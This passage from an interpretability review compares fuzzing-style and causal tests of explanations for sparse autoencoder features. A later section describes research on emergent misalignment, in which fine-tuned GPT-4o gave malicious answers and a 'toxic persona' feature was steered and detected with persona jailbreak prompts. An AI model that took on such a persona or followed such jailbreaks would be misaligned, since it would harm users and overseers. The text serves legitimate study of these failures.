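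Huang and colleagues' result also can't show that any particular explanation failed. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would have failed. Most of the 80,000 explanations must have had simulation scores below 0.8, because only about 1,700 in the whole collection reached that level. Although the ranking put the most confident explanations first, the two tests still covered rather different sets.

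### Comparing features instead of explanations

Paulo and colleagues compared the fuzzing and intervention scores of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. They expected some features to score badly on fuzzing because their effects are easier to describe than the texts that activate them. At layer 32, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with low fuzzing scores had effects that were, on average, somewhat easier to explain. There was little correlation in early layers, because almost all the intervention scores there were small. There was also little at layer 41, the last layer, though they say the reason is less clear.

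The fuzzing and intervention scores are for different explanations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanation scored by fuzzing, based on texts that activate the feature. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the one scored by intervention, based on the tokens that steering promoted. If a feature scores 0.9 on fuzzing and close to zero on intervention scoring, it has a good description of its inputs and a poor description of its effects. The scores don't show whether the good description would have predicted the effects, because intervention scoring wasn't applied to it.

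The missing experiment would be simple, because the intervention score can be computed for any explanation. A researcher could compute it for each feature's input-side explanation and check whether explanations with higher fuzzing scores tend to have higher intervention scores. Scoring the input-side explanation and the one that also uses evidence about outputs on the same steered texts would also show how much the extra evidence helps.

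Even as a comparison of features, the correlation is hard to interpret, because noise in either score pulls it towards zero. Let $R_f$ and $R_s$ be the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that comes from stable differences between features. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_f\,R_s}$$

Both scores are noisy for a single feature, so a weak observed correlation could reflect a moderate true one. For example, if both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as −0.2. But noise would not turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one, and anyone who uses fuzzing scores to pick features for steering would need a strong positive correlation.

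Fuzzing scores are lower in the first few layers and then stay about constant, while intervention scores rise towards the end of the model. Pooling features from all layers could therefore produce a positive correlation even if the two scores were unrelated within each layer. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by comparing features within a layer.

Their result does support one practical conclusion, which is that a low fuzzing score is a bad reason to discard a feature.

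Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite this finding as a weak negative correlation between natural-language explanations and the causal role of features. That slightly overstates the finding, for the reason just given. Their own study also compares features, but it doesn't use written explanations. They sampled 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, projected each feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and kept the top 20 tokens. They then computed two scores from each list.

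The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. If a feature's activation peaks on a listed token in 45 of 50 sentences, the input score is 0.9. The output score measures whether steering makes the model write a listed token. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers add ten times the prompt's highest feature activation to the feature under test. They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and calculate

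$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token the model might plausibly write, and the score is roughly the token's gain in probability.

Arad and colleagues found that few features had both a high input score and a high output score, and most had at least one score near zero. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

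Two of their examples show that a feature can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on words like "primary", and its list also consists of forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has forms of "hair" in its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength makes the model write a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

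Neither score measures what fuzzing measures. The input score is high only if a feature is active on the same words that its decoder direction promotes. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 because it is active on words other than the ones it promotes, but an explainer might still describe those words accurately and earn a high fuzzing score. The rarity of features with two high scores therefore shows only that features seldom promote the words they respond to. Features with good input-side explanations may still often have clear effects.

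A few features score high on both, and they tend to promote words that often appear alongside the ones they respond to. One in layer 18 has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, and its list is mostly forms of "contact". When Arad and colleagues steered it, the model kept writing "lenses". "Contact" describes the input well, but someone relying on that description might have expected more text about contacting people.

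The output score helped in choosing features to steer with. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Selecting features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random selections of the same size brought no real gain. Part of the improvement comes from favouring late layers, where the average was about 0.8 even without selection. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count words from the same list.

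The test on the steering benchmark AxBench avoids that problem because a language model grades how well the steered text expresses the named concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The table shows results for features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
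| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain by comparing the third row with the first. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the first two rows differ because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable grader. The filtered average also covers only the features that pass the filter, while the prompting figures cover all the concepts, so some of the remaining improvement may come from leaving out hard cases. Still, a feature's measured effect on one neutral prompt helped predict how well it would steer, and measuring that effect took a single run of the model.

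### The same explanation in both tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues address the question more directly because they give each description both an input-side test and an output-side test. They sampled 9,600 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

The input-side test is related to fuzzing and resembles EleutherAI's generation scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five. This rule is lenient, because a description can pass even if only one of the first five sentences activates the feature, as long as none of the second five does. A description fails if none of the ten sentences activates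 the feature, because the averages are then equal.

For the output-side test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at each of four increasing strengths, which gives 12 texts of up to 25 tokens. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 in the same way, each with a different random feature. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and all three sets and picks the set that matches. The description passes if GPT-4o mini picks the set made with the described feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

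The pass rate therefore needs a correction. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $q$ of the descriptions and guesses for the rest, the pass rate is

$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{3A - 1}{2}$$

Pass rates reached about 66% for features of the residual stream and 45–50% for features of the feed-forward layers. After correcting for lucky guesses, the judge recognized the feature in about 49% and 18–25% of cases. Even these figures may overstate how good the descriptions are, because the judge only has to find the best match among three options. The two alternatives come from random features, so they rarely resemble the correct option, much like the random texts in a fuzzing test. If the alternatives were texts about cookery and software, even a vague description of a war-related feature could be enough to pick the right one.

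Descriptions written from activating texts generally did better on the input-side test, and those from VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output-side test, with margins as large as 15–30%. For neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions from the research group Transluce, which had generated several drafts per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. The Transluce descriptions did best on the input-side test, but VocabProj and TokenChange still beat them on the output-side test, so selecting descriptions for accuracy about inputs did not close the gap in accuracy about outputs.

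Descriptions that drew on both kinds of evidence did well on both tests. For Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6–10%. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once worked better on the input-side test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output-side test. Descriptions based on VocabProj and TokenChange alone, with no activating texts, were only 3.5 points behind on the input-side test for Gemma's residual-stream features. So for many features, what activates the feature has a good deal in common with how it affects the output.

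These pass rates are for whole groups of descriptions, so they don't show how often the same description passes both tests. If 60% pass the input-side test and 50% pass the test of effects, the share that passes both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. At 10%, descriptions that passed the input-side test would be much less likely to pass the other than those that failed it. At 50%, every description that predicted the effects would also have predicted the inputs.

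In the manual comparison of 100 Gemma features, 13% had input-side and output-side descriptions with no clear relation. One feature in layer 19, for instance, has an input-side description about notable places, organisations and events, and an output-side description about self-reflection and purpose. Poor descriptions are unlikely to account for most of these mismatches, because all of the descriptions had passed the tests. With a sample of 100 features, the true share of unrelated pairs could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

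Boggust and colleagues scored the same explanations with both fuzzing and steering. They evaluated 100 features per layer in one autoencoder for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. The fuzzing test used 50 activating texts and 50 random ones for each feature. The random texts had the same pattern of marks as the activating ones, which should prevent the shortcut Chen found, where the position of the marks reveals the answer. The steering score was FADE's faithfulness measure, which compares how often steered and ablated continuations express the concept.

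Each cell in the table gives the average fuzzing score followed by the average faithfulness.

| How the explainer worked | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 texts with active tokens marked | 0.88 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.40 |
| From 5 texts listed token by token with activations | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.30 |
| From 10 marked texts, in a structured language | 0.83 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.28 |

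The first method was best on both measures for all three autoencoders, but the other two didn't rank in the same order on both. On GPT-2, the structured explanations beat the second method on fuzzing by 0.03 but trailed it by 0.09 on faithfulness, which measures how well explanations predict the effects of steering.

The length of an explanation may affect its faithfulness score. The first method's explanations had a median of 139 characters, compared with 55 for the second and 41 for the structured language, and average faithfulness is the same or lower with each drop in length. A longer explanation mentions more things that a judge could find in a steered text. But the methods also differ in how many examples the explainer sees and in what format, so three methods are too few to isolate the cause.

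Fuzzing and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.74 across the nine pairs of averages, but this is very weak evidence about individual explanations. The published standard deviations imply that about 97% of the variation in faithfulness is between features in the same group, and averaging removes it. Two methods can differ consistently on both measures even if fuzzing scores don't predict faithfulness within either method.

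The standard deviations allow a rough answer to the main question. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which they reach only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. For the first method on GPT-2, the average faithfulness is 0.52, so the maximum is 0.50, and the actual standard deviation is 0.46. Most explanations must therefore score close to 0 or 1. About half of them name something that steering produces in nearly every text at some strength, and most of the rest name something that it hardly ever produces.

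Yet nearly all of these explanations did well on fuzzing, where the average was 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.10. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far below an average, at least 76% of them scored above 0.7. The mean and standard deviation of faithfulness likewise imply that at least 40% scored below 0.5 on that measure. These two groups have to overlap:

$$76\% + 40\% - 100\% = 16\%$$

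So at least 16% of the explanations scored above 0.7 on fuzzing but below 0.5 on faithfulness (at least 12% after allowing for rounding in the published figures). This minimum holds however the two scores are related. If they were unrelated, the share would be at least 31%.

A low faithfulness score does not always mean that the explanation is wrong about the feature's effects. The feature may suppress the concept, and Boggust and colleagues used only ten random texts per feature. High scores may also be unreliable, because the largest of the three steering multiples (1, 10 and 100) may be strong enough to make the model repeat itself. Such strong steering may partly explain why faithfulness is much higher here than in the original FADE experiments, where Neuronpedia's descriptions scored roughly 0.2.

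Those FADE experiments also applied both kinds of test to the same descriptions. The input-side test was clarity, which is also related to fuzzing. Better explainers mainly improved clarity, which agrees with the Transluce result. DAFI scores well on both sides, but it writes a separate statement for each, so its scores don't show that one statement can do well on both.

### The five comparisons side by side

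| Study | Units | Input-side test | Causal test | Same explanation in both tests? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL neurons | Relative of fuzzing: does the neuron activate on words that fit, and does the explanation cover what activates it? | Swapping activations between prompts | Partly: the causal test covered groups of neurons with similar explanations | F1 of 0.56; causal effect about the same as for random neurons, except for numbers |
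| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B features | Fuzzing | Intervention score | No: two explainers with different evidence | Slight negative correlation at layer 32; little in early layers or at layer 41 |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Features of three models, and Llama neurons | Relative of fuzzing: do sentences written from the description activate the feature? | A judge picks the matching set of steered texts out of three | Yes | Input-side descriptions better on the first test, output-side descriptions better on the second |
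| Arad and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B features | Overlap between activating tokens and promoted tokens | Gain in probability of promoted tokens | No written explanations | High values on both are rare; filtering by output score improves steering |
| Boggust and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B features | Fuzzing | Faithfulness under steering | Yes | Fuzzing averages of 0.77–0.88, faithfulness averages of 0.28–0.52 |

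## What explains a disagreement between the two tests?

An explanation can score well on fuzzing and fail a causal test for at least five reasons, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which one applies. For each of the four possible outcomes, the table lists likely causes and a useful next experiment. Here, an explanation passes a test if it scores clearly higher than explanations shuffled between features, and both tests must use the same explanation.

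| Fuzzing | Causal test | Possible causes | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The explanation is right about both sides, or it is too broad and both tests are too easy | Add hard negatives, and ablate the feature where it is naturally active |
| Fails | Passes | The feature is easier to describe by its effect, or the steering was so strong that the model just repeated a few words | Rewrite the explanation as a claim about the output, and test it on new prompts at a lower strength |
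| Passes | Fails | The explanation names the trigger but not the effect, the effect comes later, the model doesn't use the feature on these inputs, other components compensate, or the concept is split over several features | Measure whether the output changes at all |
| Fails | Fails | The explanation is wrong, the feature has no simple pattern, the scorer is too weak, or the feature was inactive in the test | Check that the feature is active, then try the scorer on cases with known answers |

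### Features that are easier to describe by their effect

The "reputation" feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B probably fails the input-side test but passes the causal one. It has a clear effect on the output and a detection score of only 0.6, although Paulo and colleagues give no fuzzing score for it. Words about reputation can follow quite different texts, such as "the scandal badly damaged the company's" and "a restaurant with a well-earned". A scorer given these texts with "company's" and "earned" marked is unlikely to connect the two.

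EleutherAI found a similar case in a Pythia model, among features involved in classifying people's biographies. The feature is active on function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no pattern in the words before them. It then received the ten tokens that the decoder direction promotes most, all forms of "she" and "her", and revised its explanation to mention female pronouns. A pronoun can naturally follow a comma or an "and", so the feature may well have a consistent role even though it is active on an odd mix of tokens.

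The evidence for the revised explanation of the pronoun feature comes from the model's weights, so the explanation still needs to be tested with an intervention. If it is right, ablating the feature at those commas and function words should make "she" less likely as the next word.

A researcher can also make the input-side test fairer to such features by giving the scorer the subject model's most likely next words at each marked token, so that it doesn't have to predict them. Those words should be computed with the feature ablated, because otherwise the feature's effect on them would reveal where it is active. If the score then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the explanation was adequate and the original task was too hard. If it stays at 0.6, something else determines when the feature is active.

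### Why an accurate explanation can fail a causal test

When fuzzing succeeds and the causal test fails, the first thing to check is how much the edit changed the output. The KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions measures this without using the explanation. A large divergence means the feature affects the output but the explanation doesn't describe how. The explanation probably covers only what activates the feature, as it might for the feature that is active on "contact" and makes Gemma 2 write "lenses". An explanation based on the feature's effects should then do better on new prompts.

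A divergence near zero leaves four other causes, which different experiments can separate.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The effect comes later | Run the edited and unedited models on the same long text and compare their predictions at every position | The predictions differ beyond the tokens first measured |
| The model doesn't use the feature on these inputs | Ablate it here together with related features, and alone on other tasks that involve the concept | Adding it to the joint ablation makes no difference here, though it may matter elsewhere |
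| Later components compensate | Hold the later components at their original outputs during the ablation | The effect grows |
| The concept is split over several features | Ablate the related features together | The joint effect is much larger than that of one feature or of a random set of the same size |

Late effects are easy to miss because Paulo and colleagues' intervention test ends after eight new tokens. If a feature is active on a character's name and carries the character's gender, but the next pronoun comes 30 tokens later, the test would miss the effect on that pronoun. Generating longer texts helps only partly, because two sampled texts soon differ by chance. If the model reads the same text with and without the edit, any difference in its predictions at the pronoun must come from the edit.

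### When other components compensate

Compensation is the best-studied of these causes, although the experiments were on attention heads, neurons and whole layers, not autoencoder features. In one example, *The Hydra Effect* ablated the attention part of layer 18 in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more to the same answer. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with parts missing.

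Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared two changes after an ablation: the change in the correct next token's logit, and the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through later components:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

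If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head even improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by the same factor.

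Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the direct loss is 0.5, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the direct loss without any response from other components. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value would remove this part of the repair.

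Compensation sounds like a backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the later components were already working against the signal, and that removing it simply removes their opposition. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened this signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the correct verdict. A backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. What they found was close to a straight line:

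$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the signal is absent, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. For instance, if $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the component lowers the correct verdict by 1.5 in the unedited model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is absent. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

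These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the main experiments use only one task. But the account changes how to interpret a weak ablation effect. If a feature adds 2 to the logit of a legal term and its counterweights subtract 1.6, ablating the feature lowers the logit by only 0.4. "Promotes legal terms" still fairly describes what the feature itself adds, while the 0.4 drop measures how much the model's output depends on it.

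Holding later components fixed shows a feature's direct contribution, but it is less useful for early features, which may act mainly through later components. The experiment blocks that route, so a small direct effect from a feature in layer 5 is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### When a concept is split over several features

Ablating two features together can reveal that a feature matters even when ablating it alone has little effect. Suppose the output depends on the larger of two activations, $\max(a_1, a_2)$, and both are 1. Ablating either feature alone changes nothing, but ablating both reduces the output to 0. If each feature instead adds 0.1 to the output, ablating both reduces it by 0.2, the sum of two effects that were too small to notice. A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects is therefore a sign that one feature can substitute for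 the other.

Ahmad and colleagues saw something like this in the models where two neurons carried the verdict. Changing both neurons affected the later components more than changing either one alone. For small changes, the effect of changing both was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. When they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

How a concept is divided may also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. The November 2026 study *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors. It matched features between two autoencoders by how similar their decoder directions were. The table shows how often ablating the matched feature had nearly the same effect as ablating the original.

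| Encoder and layer | Matched features that reproduce the effect | A weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 13% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 43% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 70% | 72% |

None of the ablation results carried over to autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random, or to randomly shuffled matches. So the matches are better than chance, but an ablation result often holds for only one dictionary, not for the encoder in general.

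The last column shows the results of testing whether splitting explains the failures. If one feature had become three in the second autoencoder, a combination of those three should reproduce its effect. The researchers tried a weighted sum of all the features and a greedy search that combined up to eight, but neither helped much. In each of the three settings, the weighted sum succeeded for at most 11 of the pairs with dissimilar directions, which numbered between 544 and 2,048. The second autoencoder seems to have divided the activity into different features instead of splitting the same ones into smaller pieces.

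Image encoders don't generate text, and the study didn't test explanations, so its percentages may not apply to language models. But the study does suggest a check for a feature that passes fuzzing but has no effect when ablated. A researcher can find a feature with the same explanation in a second autoencoder and ablate that one. If the second feature has a clear effect, the first result was partly due to chance in training.

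### When the two tests agree

An explanation can pass both tests even though each test supports a different claim. Suppose a feature is active on the word "sorry", and steering it makes the model apologise. The explanation "apologies" passes both tests. But the feature becomes active only after someone has written "sorry", so it can't cause the model to begin an apology. Ablating it might make apologies shorter but not rarer. A researcher who wants to know why the model apologises needs to look at the tokens before the first "sorry" and ablate the features that are active there.

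If an explanation fails both tests, the cause may only be a weak scorer, especially if the same small model scores both. Changing the scoring method is an easy first check. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation from layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B about verbs and connecting words that often indicate movement or progression. It scored 0.04 on simulation but 0.74 on embedding similarity. In one text, the simulation scorer predicted activity on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down". The explanation had identified the right kind of text but not the words where the feature was active. Another explanation, about words like "plus" that join or contrast things, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding similarity.

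Researchers also need to check the causal scorer. If the explanation is "legal terms", they can write a few continuations with legal terms and a few without, and ask the scorer to tell them apart. If the scorer fails, its judgments of steered text can't be trusted. If it succeeds and the feature was active in the test, it is more likely that the explanation is wrong or that the feature has no short description.

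### A persona feature in GPT-4o

In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers steered a labelled feature in both directions. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers caused it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects like health and car maintenance, then searched an autoencoder's 2.1 million features for the ones responsible.

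They started with 1,000 features whose average activation had risen strongly on 44 test prompts. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and took the 40 with the strongest effect. For these, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment best. They interpreted what the features represent only after selecting them.

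They called the most effective feature "toxic persona". In the pre-training data, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues tested the input side of this label with 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Another model judged which jailbreaks ask the assistant to adopt a rule-breaking persona. The feature's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random persona jailbreak activates the feature more than a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time. It separated them from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. This second result is better evidence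 for "persona" over the simpler label "jailbreak", because the other jailbreaks are hard negatives. Like detection, though, this test scores whole prompts, so it doesn't show which tokens activate the feature.

The "toxic persona" label also corresponds to fairly specific effects. Steering with this feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate about facts, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed mixtures of bad behaviour that matched no single feature, so "toxic persona" can't fully explain what fine-tuning did to them.

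Raising the feature in the original GPT-4o also improved its predictions of the incorrect advice and worsened its predictions of nearly all the correct advice. This suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen the feature, since training rewards better predictions. The result also doesn't depend on a model's judgement of which answers are malicious.

The suppression result shows that steering the misaligned model away from the feature's decoder direction makes it behave better, but not that the model needed the feature to behave badly. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of that direction at every token, using the largest multiple that kept the model coherent. This can push the feature's activation below zero, whereas ablation would only set it to zero.

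*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in four open models, gives a good reason to keep these claims separate. Raising features linked to safe behaviour could also suppress misalignment. After Gemma 2 was trained on bad medical data, raising a feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers" cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%, but a lack of polite uncertainty presumably hadn't caused the misalignment. Also, the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it across the three kinds of training data.

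Vetter and colleagues also reversed the order of the OpenAI study, which makes theirs a better test of explanations. They read the explanations first, chose features with labels such as deception, manipulation or jailbreaks, and then steered them. Steering 25 of the 126 chosen features induced misalignment. They also steered 50 features per model picked at random from the same pool, which contained the features that fine-tuning had changed most. In the three models with reported averages, the highest rate of misaligned answers averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features and at most 0.2% for the random ones.

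The explanations were therefore informative about the features' effects, but about four in five of the chosen features did not have the effect their labels suggested. Some labels may also have been wrong about the inputs, and fuzzing each one would show how many were. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the researchers tried extra steering strengths on the promising ones.

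### An order for the tests

The persona studies suggest an order in which cheap tests come first and each result helps in designing the next test.

1. Write down the prediction before running anything. For the persona feature, it could be that ablation will make a misaligned model give fewer malicious answers but no fewer factual errors. A label written after steering can't fail in this way. The prediction should include the score that counts as a pass, as the study of image encoders did when it fixed its tolerance in advance.

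2. Use held-out text for both tests. The fuzzing texts must be new to the explainer, and the steering prompts must not be the ones that researchers used to select the feature. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features partly by their effects on the 44 test prompts, so the effects on those prompts are probably somewhat inflated. Their later tests on a broader set of prompts are more informative.

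3. Add hard negatives, such as the jailbreaks without a persona. This costs little more than ordinary fuzzing, and it can rule out a broad label before anyone spends effort on interventions.

4. Ablate the feature where it is naturally active, and keep any steering within its natural range. Ahmad and colleagues' scale helps here. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the average of the two activations, $\Delta$ the second activation minus the first, and $v$ the value after an edit to the first prompt. The strength of the remaining signal is $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. If the activations are 4 and 0, setting the feature to zero gives $\lambda = -1$, the natural value for the opposite answer. If they are 4 and 2, zero gives $\lambda = -3$, well outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line. Replacing 4 with 2 would be the more natural edit.

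5. Repeat the intervention with random features. They should come from the same pool as the tested feature, as in Vetter and colleagues' comparison, and have similar activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend null edits, which run the whole procedure without changing the feature. If a null edit changes the output, there is an error in the procedure.

6. Ablate related features together if the single ablation had little effect. This comes last because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features can form 1,013 different sets of two or more. A practical approach is to ablate all ten persona features in a misaligned model and then restore them one at a time. If misalignment returns when a particular feature is restored, that feature is enough to bring it back while the other nine are absent. If it returns whichever feature is restored, the ten are at least partly interchangeable,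 and single ablations would have made each of them look unimportant.
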